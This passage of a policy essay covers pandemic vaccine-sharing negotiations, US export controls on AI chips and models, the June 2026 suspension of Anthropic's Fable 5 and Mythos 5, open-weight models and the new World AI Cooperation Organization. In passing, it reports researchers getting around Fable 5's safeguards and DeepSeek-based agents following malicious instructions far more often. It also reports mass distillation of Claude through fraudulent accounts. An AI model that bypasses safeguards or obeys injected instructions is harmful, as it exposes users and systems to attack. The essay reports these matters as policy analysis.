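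Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If they had all taken part, a 20% share would have been 2.2 billion doses, slightly more than COVAX had promised for that year. The donated half would have been about what COVAX delivered. WHO would also have received a share of the earliest doses, when supply was scarcest. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, objects that only the 10% donation is guaranteed, because the rest depends on each manufacturer's nature and capacity. An export ban like India's could also stop doses from leaving the country that makes them. The agreement only recognises that emergency trade measures should be "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary".

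Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that pathogen samples give countries reliable bargaining power, because a company can often get the same pathogen from somewhere else, and because it may be technically impractical to prove which sample or sequence a product came from. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic supports this. Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and its American government partners had settled the design of their vaccine without needing a sample or signing a contract. Once a country has shared a sequence, it cannot take it back in the way that a country without nuclear weapons can withdraw its promise not to build them. Refusing to share the sequence would also delay the vaccine that the country's own people need.

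Love would instead impose the obligations when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell its product. This would be easier to enforce, but it would return bargaining power to countries with large markets. The European Union could make a company donate doses as a condition of selling in Europe, but if Malawi alone refused permission on those grounds, it would mostly deprive its own people of the vaccine.

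The samples still matter because richer countries want them quickly and from everywhere, including places where their own scientists do not work. Vaccine makers need new strains as a virus changes. In November 2021, researchers in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant and published its sequences within days, and many countries responded by banning travellers from the region. Governments that expect such treatment have less reason to share findings quickly next time. Their bargaining power comes mainly from continuing to provide this information, and they can use it only if they agree on terms before an outbreak.

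### An unfinished annex

Governments have not yet agreed on the rules for this exchange, which the Pandemic Agreement left to an annex due by May 2026. On 22 May they extended the deadline by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two plans under discussion in July. The African countries' plan would leave samples and raw data under the control of the countries that provide them, and would bind users by contract early on. The European Union's plan would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes of access.

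Both plans include binding contracts, so the dispute is about when the obligations begin and how much the annex should settle. More than eighty countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that imposing full obligations from the first stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. That worry is reasonable for a university laboratory that may never sell anything. But if anyone can download a sequence without registering, WHO may be unable to show which company owes it vaccines.

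The two sides still disagreed when talks resumed that September. Almost every regional bloc called for binding contracts, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained of "ideological polarisation" and warned that it could derail the agreement (Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found the mood calmer and the positions converging, though the September round ended without consensus.

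After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for adopting the annex. The resolution that adopted the Pandemic Agreement allows countries to sign it only after the annex is adopted, and the agreement then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. As of early December 2026, therefore, no manufacturer is obliged to supply WHO with doses under the agreement.

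## Supplier governments' control of AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

In the disputes over medicines and industrial licences, poorer countries usually faced companies that did not want to share. American AI companies have mostly been eager to sell abroad, but the US government decides which customers they may serve. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of the most capable models, and for more than two weeks almost nobody could use them, even in the United States.

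### From the first chip controls to the Diffusion Framework

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just within the original limits. It also required licences for sales to several dozen other countries, partly because chips could reach China through them.

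Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, but American law also covers foreign products that depend on American technology or equipment. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, which build much of the essential chipmaking machinery, adopted their own restrictions. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, these governments could set the rules without consulting the buyers.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added one for the unpublished weights of certain models, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The exceptions listed in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025)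 in effect sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed | Companies based there could deploy their models almost anywhere |
| Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland | Officials would normally approve licences up to a national cap, then refuse them | Licence needed, unless an American or allied company was deploying the model |
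| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia | Officials would normally refuse | Officials would normally refuse |

The cap used a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. OpenAI alone was using computing power equivalent to 34 times that many H100s at the end of 2025. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and a government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with the US.

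Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. They could put no more than 7% in any single country outside this group. A company with a million chips could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in India, and would still have owned them.

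The control on weights applied to closed models whose training took 10^26 operations or more. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 30,000 of them would reach the threshold in a little over three months. The framework exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones.

A cap of 50,000 H100s would hardly have mattered to a country such as Malawi, which could not have paid for that many chips or powered them. The cap was a more serious obstacle for India, Brazil and the Gulf states, which had plans for large data centres. It also split the European Union, since Germany and France were in the top tier and Poland and Portugal were not.

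Companies had to comply with most of the rules from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, saying the framework stifled American innovation and gave dozens of countries second-class status. The framework remained on the books for another eighteen months.

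### Selling the American package

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government gives diplomatic and financial support to those it selects. The department had received 78 applications by July 2026. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying this was three times as many as the department had expected.

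In November the department selected its first 33 packages and announced that, from the 30th, companies could apply for help with particular foreign sales, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), a Chinese wire report. The department now calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office meant to be the main national gateway for these exports.

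Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme might simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Moon had the same doubt about the programmes that governments reported under Article 66.2 of TRIPS. A ministry that buys an American package may get very good service, but the contract determines whether its engineers learn to run or adapt a model.

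### The chip rules in December 2026

The current rules are a mixture of old controls, exceptions for favoured buyers, and an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

| Buyer | Position under American rules |
|---|---|
| A customer in China | Licence needed; since January 2026 officials consider chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Licence needed, and officials normally refuse |
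| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Licence needed since November, except for qualifying American-owned buyers |
| United Arab Emirates | No licence for government agencies and ten listed companies; licence for others |
| Other countries on the security, missile and arms-embargo lists | Licence needed, with some exceptions for close partners |
| Most remaining countries | Normally no licence for their own use |

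BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for easier licence review of chip sales to China. A seller must show that the sales will not delay chips for American customers, and its shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has sold in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips first. The easier review does not extend to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), reports that officials confirmed in May that these subsidiaries need licences wherever they are.

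The Emirates got better terms in July. The terms cover ten companies, of which eight are American, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and two are Emirati, G42 and Core42. The Emirati companies' permission expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it unless they have become American companies by then. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) justifies the terms by the country's military cooperation and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Few poor countries could offer anything comparable. Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in civilian nuclear agreements, where suppliers mainly helped their friends.

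According to BIS (2026), the November rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting computing power in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a licence is required if the seller knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

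If a Kenyan company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers without a licence and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm, the change of use alone can require American permission, even though the company owns the chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

In Malaysia, a qualifying American cloud company can import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned competitor has to apply for one. The exemption is understandable if officials trust American companies more to keep out forbidden customers, but it also makes renting computing power from Americans easier for Malaysians than owning it. The rules still depend heavily on what sellers know about their customers. Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that Nvidia was expanding its compliance work just before its chief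 executive was due to testify to Congress.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

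On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

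The letter followed a report that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the problem grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor weaknesses, which other companies' models could also find.

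Both accounts come from interested parties, and the letter gave no details of the danger. The government and Anthropic were already in court over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a security risk, so it was reasonable to suspect a grudge. But that month officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models, which suggests they were not worried about Anthropic alone.

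On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not cover Fable 5, the version the public had been using. OpenAI announced the same day that its new models would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

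The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about failed safeguards, and computing power for government testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

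### Is hosted access an export?

If a company in California shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its own office, American law treats this as an export to India. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.

The letter of 12 June relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department stop exports that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. To bar a Canadian lawyer from using Fable 5, the department had to treat the model as controlled technology, treat using it over the internet as receiving that technology, and apply the restriction to every foreigner.

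The second step is the weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), adds that since 2009 officials had repeatedly treated cloud services as outside export control if the foreign user could not download the software.

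The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Some of the technology does leave the country this way. But the Harvard Law Review compares this with finished software, from which a skilled person can also recover something like the source code. The rules do not treat showing such software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The risk of distillation is a good reason to block a customer who sends millions of suspicious questions, but not a hospital that sends a few hundred.

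Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone develop a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, which the user would clearly have received. This argument would not cover a translated letter or a tax calculation, so a total ban would make sense only if the model's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

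Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use the military-intelligence rule against people of every nationality. The firm also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. BIS probably lacks this power now, since Congress would otherwise have little need to grant it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026.

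Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority by issuing the directive. A week later, the directive was no longer in effect. A government can therefore cause considerable disruption by using such letters briefly, before any court rules on them.

The November chip rule requires a licence for chips that will serve a Chinese customer, so nobody has to decide whether the customer's remote use of them is an export. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the category for model weights. That category was American law's only published standard for deciding which weights need a licence, though the Commerce Department can still send letters about individual models.

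### Allies, foreign companies and "trusted partners"

European officials had negotiated for weeks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered it to the EU in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June, the US government restored access for selected organisations, all of them American. Foreign teams protecting banks and public services, which attackers also target, therefore had to wait longer than their American counterparts.

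The directive also affected people who test models for danger. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the directive still covered its British staff because they were foreign nationals. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes leaves governments with less evidence about what the models can do and makes them less ready for a shared crisis.

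At the G7, governments discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Countries included in the scheme would be better off than under the June directive, because their access would not depend on a letter to one company. Chatham House expects the scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without. A bank in Lagos may use much the same software as a bank in London, but under such a scheme it could learn about a weakness in that software later than the London bank.

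HSF Kramer recommends that foreign companies make contingency plans in case an important model suddenly becomes unavailable. A large bank can keep a second supplier ready and test its systems with both. This is harder for a small firm or a poor country's health ministry, which may have struggled to pay for one supplier. A second American supplier would also be little help if Washington restricted both.

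### Security and dependence

The security case for the controls rests on these models' ability to attack software. Anthropic, which had every reason to want the controls lifted, wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Hospitals, banks and power companies around the world use much of the same software, so one weakness can expose thousands of them, and repairs take time to reach them all. If officials learn that a model's safeguards may have failed, they may not have a month to find out how badly. The argument for suspending access immediately is that officials can restore it later, but can't undo an attack that has shut down a hospital.

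A similar argument supports controlling chips and weights. BIS warned in 2025 that advanced models could help people develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. If frontier models are trained only in the United States and allied countries, those governments can inspect the developers and intervene in an emergency. If a hostile government obtains the weights, nobody can take them back. An international body might judge such cases poorly, because its members would include governments that carry out cyberattacks themselves.

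The concern about dependence is just as serious. A hospital in Nairobi that used Fable 5 to summarise patient records would have lost the model on 12 June through no fault of its own, and neither it nor the Kenyan government could have appealed. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at least knows which promises it must keep, whereas no promise by Kenya would have kept Fable 5 running. A government that can switch off a hospital's software for security reasons could also threaten to do so in a trade dispute, and customers have to plan for that even if it never happens.

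Restrictions may also achieve less than supporters hope. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If Anthropic was right that older models could find the same weaknesses, the shutdown gave defenders little protection. Nationality is also a crude test, since the directive itself barred a Canadian nurse from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal.

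The security case is much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Mythos was a specialised tool for a few dozen organisations, and a government can reasonably want to know who they are. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable for ordinary work, so even a short suspension needed better evidence than the public saw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard process for assessing such risks, with proportionate remedies. That would address many of the foreign customers' complaints, but those customers cannot make the US government adopt it.

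Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that the government applied rules designed for separate shipments to a service that people anywhere can use at any time. This mismatch accidentally gave foreign customers some protection in June, because the directive could not cut them off without also cutting off Americans. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect information about users' citizenship. If Anthropic can sort its customers by nationality next time, Americans will keep their access, and the US government will face less domestic pressure to restore foreign customers' access.

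## Open-weight models and the Chinese and United Nations offers, 2023 to 2026

The US government could cut people off from Fable 5 because Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled. No government can cut off a hospital in Nairobi in this way once the hospital has copied an open-weight model onto its own machines. Since 2023, companies have released increasingly capable open-weight models without any treaty requiring it, and China now presents its companies' open models as a service to developing countries.

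### How far the open models lag

In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta released the next version openly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell it. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on several tests.

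Researchers measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model first matching it. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in November 2024. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average of three months. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

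These figures cover different models and periods, so they do not show a steady trend. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. The lag may be longer in everyday work than in tests, because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. The comparison also leaves out models the leading companies have built but not released. Even so, a lag of months is very short for industrial technology. Hyundai, for example, needed years to develop the kind of engine that Mitsubishi would not share.

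### Who uses AI, and who owns the computers

Use has spread much less evenly. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Microsoft counted users of its own software and adjusted the totals for internet access and for devices that run other software. This method can easily miss people who have only a phone, so it may understate use in poorer countries.

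Anthropic compared countries' shares of Claude use with their shares of the world's working-age population. In 2025, Singapore's share of use was more than four times its population share, while India's was about a quarter of its population share and Nigeria's about a fifth. These figures cover only Anthropic's customers, who may be richer than other companies' users.

Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which probably explains much of the difference. But most users in Africa were presumably using the version on DeepSeek's own computers, which the company can change or withdraw. An open-weight model protects users from a shutdown only if somebody else runs a copy.

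AI computing power is more concentrated than AI use. In a 2025 survey by Epoch AI, China had about 15% of the capacity of large AI computing clusters, and all countries other than China and the United States together had about 10%. The survey relied on public information and covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain.

In July 2026 a new UN scientific panel warned that poorer countries might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in a UN announcement that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. His point is close to what Cohen and Levinthal found about companies, and it suggests that free weights will help some countries much more than others.

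### What a download includes

The weights of a large model need a lot of memory:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A parameter is one of a model's learned numbers. Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model size | Memory at 4 bits per parameter | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
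| 32 billion | 16 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | At least 18 H100s |

The largest of these is the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that is named in the headlines listed beside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At $30,000 for each H100, a common price in 2023 and 2024, the chips alone would cost $540,000. Serving many users at once would require extra memory. A ministry could afford this, but a district hospital would have to use a smaller model or rent the hardware. Any cloud company may host most open-weight models, so the hospital could at least choose among competing suppliers and switch if its supplier raised the price.

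A downloaded model does not receive fixes automatically. When Anthropic trained a filter against the method that had alarmed the US government, it could protect every Fable 5 user at once. The owner of a downloaded model has to find out about a weakness, obtain or develop a fix, and install it. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The centre belongs to a government that is China's rival, but the problem it describes is real for a buyer with no security staff.

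Quality in local languages is another weakness. In 2024 David Adelani and colleagues tested models in seventeen African languages, and the best open model's score was only 63% of the best closed model's. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the result shows that a small lag in English can hide a much larger one in other languages. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes a paper from the scientific panel, reports that substantial gaps remain in many languages and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them.

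Open weights let local engineers work on this themselves. Singapore's national AI programme adapts foreign models to Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen and trained further on more than 100 billion tokens (words and parts of words) from the region. This version can run on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Singapore could change suppliers because it had engineers who could adapt whichever model was best, but most countries that might want to copy it have far fewer such engineers.

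### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can be very cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a small version of LLaMA, which then followed instructions much better.

Later that year Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's confident style, but their factual knowledge improved little. At first, reviewers who saw a few answers judged the copies nearly as good as the original. Distillation works better when the answers include worked steps and cover the skill the developer wants to teach. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and they became much better at mathematics.

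American companies' terms usually forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made similar complaints about DeepSeek. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web training data might have contained text from other companies' models.

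The companies object that a rival can copy for a small fee what cost them billions to develop, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Critics reply that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This makes the American companies look inconsistent, but it does not excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

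The ban on building competitors resembles the limits on a buyer's research that the Group of 77 wanted to outlaw. A Kenyan company that pays for a hosted model may use its answers to run a business, but not to learn how to make a rival product. An official applying the development test would probably object to the ban, while one applying the competition test would have to decide how much protection the developer needs to recover its costs.

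Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress depends on distillation. These companies also have strong engineers and have published new methods. If their progress depends heavily on distillation, American efforts to block it will make open-weight models fall further behind, hurting users in poorer countries too. But those users can themselves distil from an open model whose licence allows it, as R1's does. A university in Ghana could rent enough computing power to run a large open model for a few weeks, have it generate farming advice, ask local experts to correct the advice, and use the corrected version to train a small model that runs on a laptop.

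### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a global organisation for AI on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The same day, Chinese officials published an action plan that described AI as "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there.

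The founding members include Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November China counted 38 founding members.

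The official descriptions of the agreement are general. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, adds wider access to AI technologies and services, and lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions any duty to supply chips, models, training or money. China would have had good reason to publicise such a duty, so the agreement probably contains none. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, attracted China and India with a fund of a stated size.

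The agreement was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), which made China the first founding member to do so. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation was still preparing for full operations. Russia's government accepted the agreement twelve days after China (Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026)) and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing.

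President Xi Jinping said the organisation answered the call of the Global South, a common term for developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed it as a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and argued that every country needed a say in governing AI. Others see it as an attempt to gather allies. Analysts cited by TNW describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements such as the EU's AI Act. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

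Both descriptions can be true, since common technical standards may help a Tanzanian company connect software from several suppliers and also help Chinese companies sell to it. The organisation's first budget will be a better way to judge it. Members will gain something if China pays for computing time that their universities can use as they choose, even if China also gains influence, but they will gain little if the organisation mostly holds conferences.

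### The United Nations panel, the Dialogue and Bridgetown

The UN mainly offers advice and a place to talk. In 2024 its advisory body on AI reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that 118 countries belonged to none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. The General Assembly responded the next year by creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members took office in 2026. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. It assesses evidence for governments but has no power to set rules.

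Governments discussed the report on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. The United States warned there that heavy regulation would hold back discoveries, according to TNW, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality. The Chinese position had an obvious appeal for countries without AI companies to regulate.

In September, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America asked for a larger role in writing the rules. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, quotes the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, saying that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said the number of delegations raising AI at the UN had risen from five to 128 in four years.

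Negotiators in the 1970s would have recognised Wagner's complaint, but the reported demand was mostly for a voice rather than for licences or know-how. A voice is easier for rich countries to grant, but it is also worth less, because the Group of 77 already had a majority of votes at the UN and could not use it to obtain technology.

The panel's second thematic brief, in November, gave more practical advice. Countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own, and the panel does not think they need a frontier model to benefit. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that data is the most reusable investment but currently receives the least money. A country with a modest budget can produce a useful language model by combining an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel also recommends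 tests written with native speakers, so that governments can check how well a system works before buying it.

This is sensible advice for a country with a small budget, and some single-task tools for health and farming have already helped people. It also does not change where the most capable models are trained. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's approach strengthens the concentration the panel warns about. The objection would be stronger if poorer countries had a realistic way to train frontier models. For most of them, the more immediate choice is between a foreign model that works badly in their languages and one they have adapted.

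The panel published the brief a day before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November. The panel had asked for effective safeguards on frontier models while countries build up their own skills. Proposals for a UN fund for AI would go further than advice, because governments would have to commit money.

### Does rivalry help the buyers?

The Group of 77 faced one main group of technology owners, because the Soviet bloc offered few of the industrial licences that developing countries wanted. China can now offer models that are nearly as good as the American ones, and anyone can get them without negotiating. In this respect, a Malawian university is much better placed than a Malawian factory was in 1980.

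Rivalry between suppliers also helped some countries during the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain each helped India build a large steel plant. India was a big country whose support both sides wanted, and it got factories and training for its engineers. The deals did not create general rights that other countries, such as Bolivia, could also use. AI may follow the same pattern, with good terms for countries that have large markets, cheap electricity or an important location.

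Countries have less choice in computing hardware than in models. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year, and Chinese companies wanted most of those themselves. A country that needs many advanced chips therefore still depends largely on American permission. Brazil and Indonesia both signed the Shanghai agreement in July, and both have needed American licences for such chips since November. The American rule is aimed at Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, so it does not prove that the two countries are being punished for signing, but it does show that the new organisation gives its members little protection.

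A supplier can also make a customer choose between suppliers. Under American pressure, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The Emirates gained a great deal from the rivalry but gave up the option of buying from both sides. A poorer country with less to offer might have to make the same choice for a smaller reward.

Open-weight models weaken this kind of pressure, because a government can download a Chinese model and run it on American chips, or pay for an American model as well. Competition therefore gives most countries a wider choice of models than the Group of 77 had of industrial technology, but it gives only a few of them much influence over the price and supply of chips.

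### How long companies may keep releasing weights

Companies have commercial reasons for giving models away. A free model attracts developers who may later pay for cloud services, and it takes customers from rivals that charge. Chinese companies also have too few chips to serve the whole world from their own data centres, and giving models away lets others run them on hardware they pay for themselves.

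A company's reasons for releasing open models can disappear. In July 2025, after years of promoting open models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release. In September, Alibaba kept its largest model closed while continuing to release smaller ones. A company that catches up with the leaders has more to gain from charging for access, and training costs keep rising. But new companies keep arriving, and they have few other ways to win users quickly. The American start-up Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model in July 2026.

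Governments could also stop the releases. China restricted exports of the technology behind personalised recommendations in 2020, when the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok, and it could also restrict exports of model weights. It would have a security reason as well as a commercial one, because a developer cannot recall an open model after somebody finds that it helps with cyberattacks. Governments' response to Mythos 5 showed how seriously they take that danger. Releasing open models without restrictions will be harder to defend as the models come closer to such abilities.

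If developers stopped releasing open-weight models when the best one was six months behind the frontier, it would be about eighteen months behind a year later. A clinic using it to summarise patient records might hardly notice, but a bank defending itself against attackers who have newer models would notice much sooner. No treaty would oblige anyone to give the bank a newer model.

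## Proposals for sharing frontier AI, tested against the earlier record

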